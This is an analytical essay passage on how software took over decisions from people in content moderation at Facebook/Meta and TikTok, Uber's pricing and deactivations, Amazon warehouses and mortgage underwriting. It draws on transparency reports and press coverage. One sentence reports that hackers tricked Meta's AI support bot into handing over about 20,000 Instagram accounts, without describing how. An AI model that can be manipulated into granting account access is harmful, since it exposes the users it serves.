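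The arithmetic thus shows that software made most enforcement decisions overall, but not who decided the hate-speech cases. Facebook's own account suggests a change during 2020. King and Gotimer announced that software would go first "across all types of violations", removing more posts when it was nearly certain and leaving the less certain cases to reviewers. By November, Facebook (2020) described this as its current practice. Some automatic removals were mistakes. For example, software that looked for nudity removed a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, although the rules allowed such pictures and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top.

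### Who chose what reviewers saw

Facebook's reviewers used to take posts in the order users reported them. According to Rappler, Facebook announced on 13 November 2020 that AI would now sort the queue by how fast a post was spreading, how likely it was to break the rules and how serious the violation would be. The change was probably a few months older, because King and Gotimer had described the ranking before the Oversight Board began reviewing cases. Tech Brew's *Facebook Shifts Moderation Queue to Machine Learning Systems* emphasised that people would stay in the process.

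They did, but software now had much more influence over what they worked on. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook's A.I. is getting better at finding malicious content*, reports that the aim was to reduce the number of people who saw harmful posts. Take two posts of equal severity. One is 50% likely to break the rules and will get another 100,000 views, so leaving it up means an expected 50,000 views of a violation. The other is 95% likely to break the rules but will get only 200 views, which makes 190. A ranking with this aim puts the doubtful viral post far ahead of the near-certain violation. (The numbers are illustrative, and severity matters too. VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* reports that posts about suicide, terrorism or child exploitation went ahead of spam.)

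Meta says reviewers used to spend too much time on minor or plainly harmless posts because those were what users reported. If reviewers can't get through the whole queue, it makes sense to start with the posts that could do the most harm.

If reviewers never reach the end of the queue, the ranking also determines which reports nobody will read. King and Gotimer acknowledged that reviewers would be less likely to look at minor reports about posts that few people were seeing. Facebook had begun warning users in March 2020 that it might not review their reports, and blamed a shortage of reviewers. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that three years later Facebook was still telling some users "we weren't able to review your report this time". Those posts stayed up because software had rated the reports as lower risk.

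The old system had given users some influence over individual cases. Anyone could put a post in line for human review by reporting it, and a report about a cruel post with 50 readers waited no longer than one about a post with 5 million. The new ranking shifted much of that influence from users to the engineers and managers who set the priorities, and to the software that estimated each post's risk.

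### What the reviewers could decide

Reviewers had real but narrow authority over the posts that reached them. If a reviewer chose to remove a post, it came down, even if the decision was wrong. According to Barrett, Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Reviewers had much more authority over their cases than the Cigna doctors ProPublica described.

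Reviewers had little say in which decision counted as correct. Meta's *NetzDG Report* (2023) describes "comprehensive guidelines" for making decisions as consistent as possible, and Facebook wanted any two reviewers to reach the same decision about the same post. A Facebook reviewer would have risked an error mark in the weekly audit for using the kind of discretion that allowed a Dutch police officer before 1990 to let a speeding driver off with a warning.

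Outsourcing probably made it even harder for reviewers to influence the rules. Most worked for firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and Genpact, at more than 20 sites around the world. They could ask Facebook's policy experts questions every week, but the experts wrote the rules. Sarah Roberts, a scholar of content moderation whom Barrett interviewed, said that platforms gave a "mission-critical function" to their most precarious workers, who weren't technically even their employees. Almost all of the thousands of jobs created in the hiring boom of 2017 and 2018 therefore gave reviewers authority over single posts but not over the rules.

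### Which decisions moved

Case decisions moved furthest. People made a much smaller share of them, mostly because software made additional decisions rather than taking over those of reviewers. Facebook removed about 1.2 million hate-speech posts that users had reported before software found them in the last quarter of 2017 (76.4% of 1.6 million), and about the same number in the third quarter of 2020 (5.3% of 22.1 million). Over the same period, quarterly removals that began with software rose from under 400,000 to about 21 million. Users might eventually have reported some of those posts, but many would probably have stayed up without anyone at Facebook looking at them. Users also lost some of their ability to get a person to look at a post.

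Authority to review decisions stayed mostly with people. Facebook's staff routinely checked a selection of automated removals, and King and Gotimer expected reviewers to spend more of their time on appeals as software took over other work. But an appeal helped only if someone reviewed it. The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups* describes an Urdu post reporting that the Taliban were reopening schools for women and girls. Facebook wrongly removed it as praise for the Taliban. After an appeal, the post went into a special queue with fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers, and nobody ever reviewed it.

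Facebook's policy staff and executives kept authority over the rules. They banned some depictions of blackface in August 2020 and Holocaust denial that October, and software applied the new rules directly to more posts than any team of reviewers could have covered. Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, told Kahn that technology could help find and act on harmful posts but could not determine the policies. Executives also kept control over exceptions. Facebook labeled posts in which Donald Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election but left them up because it considered them newsworthy.

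Outsiders also had some influence over the rules. After the breast-cancer case, the Oversight Board advised Meta to improve how its software reads text in images, and Meta did so in July 2021. According to the Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, in one 30-day period in 2023 the improvements helped send human reviewers an extra 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed. That is a tiny number by Facebook's standards, but it shows that people could deliberately return a category of cases to human judgement.

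Facebook's policy staff could rewrite a rule whenever they liked, but they could not be sure that the software would enforce it. According to internal documents, the software couldn't reliably tell cockfights from car crashes, a problem that puzzled Facebook's researchers for weeks. In mid-2019 a senior engineer wrote that the company might never have a model that caught even most of the harmful posts in sensitive areas.

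## Content moderation since 2023, when reviewer numbers fell

Content moderation became a standard example because the number of reviewers grew, but that number is now falling. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the European Union in October 2024 and 3,738 for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on the outside firms that employ most of its reviewers. At both companies, software took over more of the reviewers' work. In decisions on individual cases, jobs and human authority have therefore fallen together, as they did in Dutch student grants.

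### TikTok's moderators in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish figures at least every six months on their moderators and their use of automation. In its first such report, TikTok (2023) described a process much like Facebook's. Software checks a video while only the uploader can see it. Moderators review the doubtful cases, along with user reports, videos that are becoming popular, and some appeals.

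| Period | Moderators in the EU | Items removed per month | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6,125 | 4.0 million | 45% |
| October–December 2023 | 6,287 | 4.3 million | 49% |
| January–June 2024 | 6,354 | 3.7 million | 80% (videos only) |
| July–December 2024 | 5,807 | 3.8 million | – |
| January–June 2025 | about 4,500 | 4.6 million | – |
| July–December 2025 | 3,674 | 18.7 million (with comments) | 93.8% |
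| January–June 2026 | 3,738 | 17.3 million (with comments) | 94.1% |

Until mid-2024, TikTok's moderator headcount rose slowly while software took on more of the removals, much as at Facebook a few years earlier. According to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024), automation removed 80% of the videos that broke its rules, up from 62% the year before. Social Media Today (2025), a trade site, reported the first drop in headcount, of 547 moderators, in the second half of 2024. Until then, headcount alone would not have shown the shift to automation.

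The makeup of the workforce also changed in ways the total didn't show. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight but lacks Maltese and Irish*, reported that English-language moderators fell from 2,334 to 1,498 in the first half of 2024 and German ones from 837 to 597. The number who worked in no particular language, and mostly checked profiles and photos, rose from 413 to 1,508. Without this last group, the workforce shrank by about 17% while the published total grew by 67 people. TikTok may have reclassified some moderators.

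### What the automated share covers

The percentages in the last column measure different things. The 2023 figures cover videos and livestreams that TikTok removed under its Community Guidelines, while the 80% covers only videos. TikTok's figure for videos alone in 2023 was 62%, well above the 49% for the last quarter of that year, so part of the apparent jump to 80% probably comes from the narrower definition.

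For the following year there seems to be no overall share at all. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), its summary for the second half of 2024, gave an accuracy rate for automated moderation but not the proportion of removals it made. For the first half of 2025, Social Media Today had automated shares for two categories. Software's share had risen from 49% in 2023 to 90% for posts about mental and behavioural health, and from 38% to 77% for youth safety. (The youth-safety baseline is puzzling. TikTok's report for the last quarter of 2023 listed only 12,001 of 1.94 million youth-safety removals as automatic, which is under 1%.)

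TikTok's reported removals rose from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, *Digital Services Act*, 2025) to 112 million in the second. This was the biggest break in the removal figures, and it came when TikTok counted removed comments for the first time (Global Dating Insights, *TikTok*). Social Media Today (2026) reported that software handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review.

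The 93.8% figure is compatible with a large rise in automation since 2024 or with none. Suppose TikTok still removed about 28 million items of the kinds it had counted before, and the other 84 million were comments. People reviewed 6.2% of the 112 million, or about 6.9 million. If none of those were comments, software removed 75% of the older kinds of content by itself, less than the 80% TikTok had reported for videos in 2024. If they were all comments, software removed 100% of the older kinds by itself.

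### Fewer removals by people

The number of removals that involved a person is a better comparison. It fell from about 2.2 million a month in the last quarter of 2023 to about 1.0 million a month in the first half of 2026. Only the later figure includes comments, so on the old definition the fall would be at least as large. Over the same period the number of moderators fell by 41%.

TikTok's moderators removed less content, both in absolute terms and as a share of all removals. At Facebook before 2022, by contrast, people kept removing about as much hate speech while software removed a great deal more.

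TikTok then added 64 moderators between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today (2026), while the automated share of removals rose from 93.8% to 94.1%. Total removals dropped to about 104 million, and those involving a person fell from roughly 6.9 million to 6.1 million. The change in the automated share is too small to support a strong conclusion, since a different mix of videos and comments could produce it, but the hiring clearly didn't shift decisions back to people.

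Removal counts also cover only some moderation decisions. They exclude videos that a moderator watched and left up and, more importantly, restrictions, such as keeping an item out of the main feed or limiting it to adults. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok removed 12.8 million items under its guidelines and restricted another 60.7 million, but its report doesn't divide the restrictions between people and software. That may be why TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024) could credit automation with "a large majority" of moderation decisions when software had made just under half of the removals.

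TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in late 2025 were correct. If that rate held for the roughly 105 million automatic removals, about 2.5 million of them were wrong. People or software can reverse such errors on appeal. In the last quarter of 2023, uploaders filed 1.6 million appeals, and TikTok restored or unrestricted about 945,000 items, some of them after earlier appeals. But TikTok said only that appeals "may be sent to moderators", so an appeal did not guarantee that a person would review the decision.

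### Direct records of who decided

Reliable data on who makes each decision would make headcount less important, and in principle the EU has such data. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms must give users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict a post, and a public database collects these statements. Each record shows whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Platforms also publish totals in their transparency reports, for which the Commission introduced a common format from July 2025.

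*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for the second half of 2025, checking all 630 million records from eight large platforms against the first reports in the new format. The results are bad enough to rule out a simple ranking of platforms by how much they automate.

X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated. The researchers consider this implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the user posted the content. X also filed only about 220,000 records, all for illegal content, although it reported 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms in its transparency report. Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million records between them and marked none as fully automated, even though Meta described extensive automated moderation in its transparency reports.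 Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions as partly automated in the database but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. TikTok marked 91% as fully automated.

Meta's own reports contradict the database's data on Facebook, which implies that a person takes part in every decision. The data on TikTok implies that a person takes part in about one in eleven.

Trujillo and colleagues could not establish the causes. The platforms may have made errors, counted differently or understood the categories differently, and the researchers want the Commission to define "solely", "partially" and "non-automated" more explicitly. If a reviewer deletes a video and matching software then deletes 1,000 copies, one company could count the copies' deletion as fully automated because nobody looked at them, while another could count it as partly automated because a person had judged the original.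 For the same work, the first company would report a fully automated share of almost 100% and the second would report zero.

These problems predate the common format, which did not remove them. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million records from September 2023 to January 2024 and found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. That finding depends on the platforms' own labels, and the paper cites earlier research in which X claimed in the database to moderate only by hand but acknowledged automated tools in its reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) listed the same contradictions for X, Facebook and Instagram.

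TikTok's data are more consistent than most. Trujillo and colleagues found that the automated share of its own-initiative actions was fairly consistent between the database and the report, although the number of actions was 169 million in one and 259 million in the other. TikTok supplied the data for both, so their agreement does not independently verify the share. The staffing data also have flaws. For example, X reported slightly more English-proficient moderators than its total number of moderators.

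Accuracy rates can mislead even when platforms calculate them correctly. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, but a *recall* of 52%, meaning it caught about half of the violations. Both figures can be correct because violations are rare. If 100 posts in a million break the rules, and software catches 52 of them and wrongly flags 2 others, it has judged 99.995% of the posts correctly but missed 48 violations.

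### Meta's replacement of reviewers

Meta's database records are so uninformative that the best evidence on its reviewers comes from its announcements and press reports. Meta (2026) said in March 2026 that it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years", deploying it in each case only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. The company also planned to use fewer outside vendors and strengthen its own workforce. Software would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and work in areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. Meta said that in early tests the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

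Large language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's summary of the same report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, dates the replacement of the first half to 2025. If that is right, Meta had automated much of the work before it announced the plan.

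The contractors lost work first, because Meta did not renew some of their contracts. Insiders told the Financial Times that Meta wanted to save billions of dollars and help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this. It trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals.

The figures changed meaning as the story spread. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was handling 50% of review tasks and that Meta wanted to reach 90%. The headline turned a share of tasks into a share of staff, and the article applied the target to all content, while the other summaries limit it to some types. Hutchinson also concluded that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads. But software had made most of Meta's enforcement decisions for years, and the new figures concern the cases that used to go to people.

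On the imaginary platform with 10 million cases a day, for example, software settles 88% and 3,000 reviewers handle the other 1.2 million. If language models take half of the reviewers' cases, the automated share rises only from 88% to 94%, but people decide 600,000 cases a day instead of 1.2 million. That drop is the same whichever cases the models take, but the number of jobs lost depends on how long those cases take to review. If all cases need the same time, 1,500 jobs go. If the models take the easy half, which reviewers decide in 24 seconds each, and leave people the cases that need two minutes, only 500 go.

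Meta defends the change on quality, saying its tests show that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The 13% is a relative figure, so the absolute improvement may be smaller than it sounds. If reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases, roughly the rate Zuckerberg conceded in 2018, the models would be wrong in 8.7%. That would still be a worthwhile improvement at Meta's scale, but an average can hide worse results in particular languages or on particular kinds of post.

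*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews that some of Meta's employees gave to the Guardian in November 2026. They said the moderation software handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removed posts it should have left up. Some teams had two-thirds or half of their former staff. Users also found it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta rejected the description and repeated its test results. The two accounts cover different things, and neither includes the figures needed to settle the dispute, such as error rates by language and the share of wrong removals that Meta reverses.

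### The decisions Meta says people will keep

Meta said in March that people would still make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", and gave as examples appeals by users whose accounts it has disabled and reports to law enforcement. Experts will also design, train, oversee and evaluate the AI systems. The shift does not change the Community Standards, so by Meta's account its staff will still decide the rules and the most serious cases, while giving up a large share of the ordinary ones.

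The examples do not include appeals over single posts. Meta told the Guardian that users can appeal if they think it has made a mistake, but this statement doesn't commit Meta to having a person hear the appeal. If one language model removes a post and another reviews the removal, people will have lost authority over both decisions, even though users can still appeal.

Software now makes some decisions about accounts as well. The same announcement introduced an AI support assistant that can reset passwords and help people who are locked out. Hackers later tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts, about 20,000 of them according to Hutchinson.

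Authority over the written rules also gives people less control than it appears to, because replacing the model can change how a rule is applied even when its wording stays the same. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. People at Meta made that choice, but it gives them strategic control only if they could predict how the switch would change decisions about posts.

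According to heise online, Meta employees have complained internally that the company lacks adequate measures of how the models perform and is introducing them too quickly. Meta disputes both claims. One employee told the Guardian that they had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem, then found that Meta had disbanded them.

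## Ride-hailing, warehouses and mortgage lending

The figures only partly support the claim that ride-hailing, warehouses and mortgage lending also added workers while software took over decisions. Uber and Amazon have added very large numbers of workers, but it is harder to show how many decisions their software took from people. For mortgage lending, the evidence on decisions is excellent, but the number of US loan officers rose during a housing boom and then fell part of the way back.

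| Decision | Who used to make it | Who or what makes it now |
|---|---|---|
| Which driver gets a trip | A controller at a minicab office | Uber's software |
| What the driver earns from it | Managers, through a fixed tariff | Uber's software, trip by trip |
| Whether a driver may keep working | The owner of the minicab firm | Uber, using ratings and complaints |
| What a warehouse worker does next | A supervisor | Largely software |
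| Whether the worker is too slow | A supervisor | Software measures the pace, and managers may act on it |
| Whether a mortgage is too risky | An underwriter at the lender | Software recommends, and an underwriter decides |

### How Uber's software manages drivers

In ride-hailing and warehouses, most of these decisions are about the workers themselves. *Algorithmic management* is software that assigns, instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, partly or entirely in place of a manager. Researchers coined the term in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing companies oversee drivers without employing them in the usual way, according to *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025).

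A passenger enters a destination, and Uber's software quotes a fare, chooses a driver and offers the driver the trip. If the driver declines, the software offers it to another driver. If the driver accepts, Uber pays for the drive to the pickup and for the trip, but not for the time spent waiting for the next offer. Minicab controllers also chose who got each job, but drivers could argue with them.

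After the trip, the passenger rates the driver out of five stars, which does some of a supervisor's work. The software averages these ratings, and a low average or a serious complaint can lead Uber to deactivate the driver's account, which ends the driver's work on the app. How much authority people have over deactivation depends on whether someone at Uber investigates the case first or merely confirms what the software has flagged.

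Drivers still decide whether to take a trip. But *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that drivers who met the researchers suspected that turning trips down would bring them fewer offers. One described the system as "indirectly forcing the driver to accept". The paper also reports that drivers whose hourly pay had held up tended to accept more trips, but the difference was small and doesn't show that Uber penalises refusals. Drivers also have ways of resisting. Riso and colleagues mention platform workers who fake their GPS position or reject orders strategically.

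Uber had 9.7 million monthly drivers and couriers in the last quarter of 2025, 19% more than a year earlier, according to its *Q4 25 Prepared Remarks* (2026). They took home just over $24 billion that quarter, an average of about $825 a month each, so many of them probably work part time or in countries where pay is low.

This growth is real, but it doesn't show that jobs grew while decisions moved to software, because Uber's software was already matching drivers with passengers long before 2024. The decisions moved when passengers and some drivers switched from minicab offices and taxi ranks to the app. To measure the change in headcount over that period, a researcher would need to count every taxi, minicab and ride-hailing driver in a city, along with the controllers, before and after Uber arrived. Uber's own total isn't enough because it counts a minicab driver who joins the app as a new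 worker.

### Dynamic pricing

When Uber started in the UK, it calculated fares from distance and time and kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced *dynamic pricing* in London, and the rest of the UK followed by summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently. Both depend on the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors Uber does not disclose. Uber had already replaced time-and-distance pay in many US cities, as The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported.

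Under the old system, a computer already priced each Uber trip by applying the tariff. The automated share was therefore close to one both before and after the change, so this is not another case of software taking over from people.

Dynamic pricing left drivers with less information about fares. Under the old tariff, a driver could work out roughly what a trip should pay and check Uber's share. With the change, Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements and later banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. In December 2024 it began showing drivers its average share for the week, but still not its share of each fare. Drivers kept the formal authority to refuse a trip, but that authority is less useful to someone who can't tell a good offer from a bad one, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

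Binns and colleagues used data-protection law to get around the secrecy. With the help of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, 258 drivers obtained their records from Uber. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Average hourly pay, counting waiting time and adjusted for inflation, was £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing and £19.06 in the year after. Excluding waiting time, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Drivers paid for fuel, insurance and repairs from these earnings. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

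Uber says its share of fares has remained stable. Its average share in the study was still 25%, although the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Yet the money Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on a trip rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24.

Uber could keep more money with the same average share because it took a larger share of expensive fares. For example, if it keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare, its shares are 10% and 40%, which average 25%. But it has kept £17 of the £50 total, or 34%.

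The researchers also tested whether drivers' experience still helped them predict their pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance, duration and time of day, and tested it on another year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 means the model predicted pay less accurately than guessing the average would. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. A model trained on 2023 trips then scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay still followed a pattern that drivers might eventually learn.

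The score of −54 probably exaggerates the break. A model trained on 2017 trips and another trained on 2019 trips both scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, even though their training data covered only the old tariff. Uber also changed how it recorded fares and commission in February 2022, which may have made that year's data a poor basis for predicting other years.

The study acknowledges that it can't establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Some drivers blamed the longer waits on a recruitment drive, and one pointed out that it costs Uber nothing to have every driver on the road at once, however little work there is. If these drivers are right, the growth in the number of drivers helped weaken their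 position.

Pay that varies without explanation is hard to plan around or challenge. The TUC (2026), the UK's federation of trade unions, says workers on dynamic pay have almost no ability to anticipate their income or verify that it is correct. Bonuses can also vary between drivers. Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes Domingo, an Uber driver who was one trip away from a $100 bonus for completing 96 rides. In some other weeks he got no bonus offer, although his friends did.

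### Have Uber's managers lost control?

Someone could object that none of this took authority away from humans. Uber's managers decided to introduce dynamic pricing, they choose the software's goals, and they can switch it off. On this view, authority passed from drivers and minicab controllers to the company, which exercises it through the software.

Most of the evidence supports the objection. Uber earned more from each hour of driving after the change, which is presumably what its managers wanted. Companies with similar software can also treat workers differently. Binns and colleagues cite a study of couriers for Wolt, a food-delivery company, who found its algorithmic management less harsh than Uber's. This suggests that managers can still choose how such a system behaves.

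Managers have limited control because they choose a goal, but the software sets the prices to reach it. Outsiders can't test how well Uber's managers predict the effect of a new version of the software on fares and pay, but Uber has plenty of data to do so.

Uber is a reasonable example of workers losing influence as their numbers grow, but a poor example of humans losing control to machines. Drivers appear to have less influence over the system they work under than they did under the tariff. One driver said they had all agreed to dynamic pricing because they had no other option.

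### The EU's rules for platforms

The European Union has tried to put people back into some of these decisions. It adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires people to make or review any decision with major consequences for working conditions, according to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*.

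Under the strictest rule, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. A platform may not dismiss or discipline these staff for overriding a system. At least every two years, it must evaluate with workers' representatives how its automated decisions affect the people who work through it. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and request a review, and the platform must answer the review request within two weeks.

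The directive applies to systems that "take or support" decisions. Riso and colleagues explain that this wording stops a platform from escaping the rules by adding a person who merely approves what the software proposes. The directive also requires that overseers have authority to override the software, which goes further than requiring only a signature. But the directive sets no minimum time for each case, so reviews could be almost as quick as those ProPublica reported at Cigna.

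The directive gives drivers weaker protection on pricing. Its definition of automated decisions includes the pricing of individual jobs, so platforms have to be open about how they set pay, but a person doesn't have to approve each price. Human approval would hardly be possible for millions of trips a day. An Uber driver in Paris should therefore gain more protection against deactivation than against a bad fare. The London drivers whose pay Binns and colleagues studied gain neither protection, because the UK has left the EU.

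Countries have been slow to pass the necessary laws. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main Czech provisions to take effect in January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May 2026 and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). It is too early to tell whether human oversight will change many decisions.

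The directive could also distort employment statistics. *EU Platform Work Directive*, by Parekh and Bell, explains that it introduces a presumption of employment, so a platform may have to prove that a worker is *not* its employee. If courts reclassify thousands of self-employed drivers, official figures could show a jump in employees even though the same people are doing the same work. A headcount that includes the self-employed avoids this problem.

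### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, to almost 1.2 million, according to a New York Times report that Picciano reproduces in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots* puts its worldwide total at 1.5 million. These figures include office staff, so they show the growth in warehouse jobs only roughly. They probably also leave out many of the contract drivers who deliver Amazon's parcels.

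In a traditional warehouse, a supervisor handed out the work, noticed who was falling behind and decided whether there was a good reason for it. Riso and colleagues describe how logistics companies replaced paper schedules with systems that record working hours, completed tasks and delivery times. The software uses these records to assign tasks and monitor workers. Typically, a scanner or screen shows a worker which item to fetch or pack next, and each scan records when the worker finished. The software can calculate the worker's pace from the gaps between scans and compare it with a target.

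A warehouse supervisor knows things the scans don't record, such as a blocked aisle or a new colleague who needed help. If the supervisor can use that knowledge to excuse a delay when the software flags a slow worker, the software has taken over only the measuring. The supervisor also loses much of the judgement if warnings go out automatically or need someone else's permission to cancel.

The New York Times credits Amazon with pioneering technology to hire, monitor and manage employees. This shows that the software spread in a company that was hiring very quickly, but not how many decisions supervisors lost. Riso and colleagues find that software in ordinary workplaces more often supports managers than replaces them, and that people oversee it more closely than they do on platforms. Amazon could be an exception, but confirming that its supervisors lost authority would require knowing how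 often they change an assignment or excuse a slow worker, and how often they are allowed to.

Using robots is separate from giving software authority over decisions, although discussions of Amazon often combine the two. Amazon told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it used robots in 75% of its deliveries, Entrepreneur reports. A robot that sorts or packs an item takes over physical work but very little authority. A company could let software assign every task in a warehouse with no robots, or fill the warehouse with robots and let a supervisor decide the staffing.

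The hiring may not last. Engadget's *New report leaks Amazon's proposed mass-automation plans* summarises internal documents in which executives expected Amazon to sell twice as many products by 2033 but to avoid 600,000 US hires by using robots. Robotics and Automation News (2025) adds that Amazon hoped to avoid about 160,000 of these hires by 2027, save $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027, and eventually automate roughly 75% of its operations. A separate internal memo described the company's new robots as critical to "flattening Amazon's hiring curve".

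The 600,000 are hires that Amazon would avoid making, so they don't imply layoffs. If growth would otherwise have required only those extra staff, its US workforce would stay near 1.2 million instead of rising to 1.8 million. The software that assigns tasks might stay the same even as robots became able to do more of those tasks. Neither the tripling of the workforce nor the later plateau would therefore show whether people or software run the warehouse.

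Amazon is mainly a case of authority moving up within a company, because managers set the targets, as they do at Uber. Warehouse supervisors lose discretion, and managers at head office can apply one standard in every building. A supervisor who quietly let a tired worker slow down was using authority that head office may never have wanted supervisors to have. The Platform Work Directive does not help Amazon's warehouse employees, because it covers only people who work through digital labour platforms.

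### How software learned to judge a mortgage

Mortgage lending decisions are much better documented. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) reports that before 1990, people at US lenders checked each application against fixed limits, including limits on the size of the loan relative to the home's value and the monthly payment relative to the borrower's income. Applications that met every limit were easy to decide. For the rest, an underwriter, the employee who assesses the risk of a loan, had to judge whether a strength in one area made up for a weakness in another.

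Lenders first tried to program computers to copy the underwriters. This was difficult because underwriters relied on intuition, and by 1995 people in the industry had begun to doubt the results. A more basic problem was that few borrowers default, so an individual underwriter rarely saw enough defaults to learn which combinations of risks were dangerous.

Statistical models could learn from far more loans. They used credit scores such as FICO, which appeared in its modern form in 1989 and summarises how reliably someone has repaid past debts. Freddie Mac, one of the two big government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, found that borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. In July 1995 it urged lenders to use these cut-offs. Fannie Mae, the other company, followed within months.

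Income mattered much less than underwriters had assumed. Borrowers usually default after something goes wrong, such as losing a job, and a low payment at the start offers little protection against losing a whole salary. Freddie Mac put these findings into a one-page worksheet for one of its lending programmes. It added up points for risk, and a loan with 15 or fewer passed. Foote and colleagues scored some imaginary loans, including these two:

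| | First loan | Second loan |
|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of the home's value | 90% (0 points) | 90% (0 points) |
| Credit score | Over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) |
| Monthly debt payments as a share of income | Over 50.5% (+30) | Under 32.6% (0) |
| Total | 14, pass | 17, fail |

The first borrower would have looked alarming under the old rules because more than half of their monthly income went to debt payments. The worksheet rated this borrower above the second, who had a far more comfortable budget but a weaker credit history.

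Freddie Mac then compared the worksheet with human underwriters, using about 1,000 loans it had bought that its inspectors thought fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them on the worksheet in a few hours, while underwriters took six months to reassess all 1,000. Both methods passed about half the loans, but they often disagreed about which ones. Over the next three years, foreclosures were almost three times as common among loans that failed the worksheet as among those that passed. The loans the underwriters had failed did about as well as the ones they had passed.

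(The test has its limits. Freddie Mac ran it on loans that a lender had already approved, so it says nothing about how well underwriters spotted the applicants they rejected at the start.)

By 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had put their models into programs for lenders, called Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter respectively. A lender typed in the details of the borrower and the loan, and the program showed how the company would treat the loan. If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. If it returned "caution" or "refer", the lender had to examine the loan more closely first.

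Freddie Mac tested later versions on the same loans. Its 1995 model accepted 44.8% of them, compared with 51.6% for the underwriters. The 2000 version accepted more than 87%, and those loans had fewer serious late payments than the smaller group the underwriters chose. Many people who would have needed a sympathetic underwriter in 1990 could by 2000 get a mortgage on the program's recommendation.

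### What underwriters still decide

Mortgage underwriters still make the final decision and can overrule the software's recommendation. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied nearly 9 million US applications from 2018 and 2019 that had gone through one of three main underwriting programs, including Desktop Underwriter. Lenders turned down about 7% of the applications the software had accepted and approved about 40% of those it had not. Overall, they disagreed with the software in 9% of cases, or roughly 800,000 times in two years.

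This is very different from the nominal reviews that former employees described at Cigna. But the 9% is an inexact measure of human judgement. A lender may reject a loan the software accepted because the software had wrong information, such as an overstated income or too high a value for the house. Many lenders also apply stricter limits of their own, and those rejections follow a rule. An underwriter who accepts a good explanation for an old missed payment is using the kind of discretion that was common before 1990.

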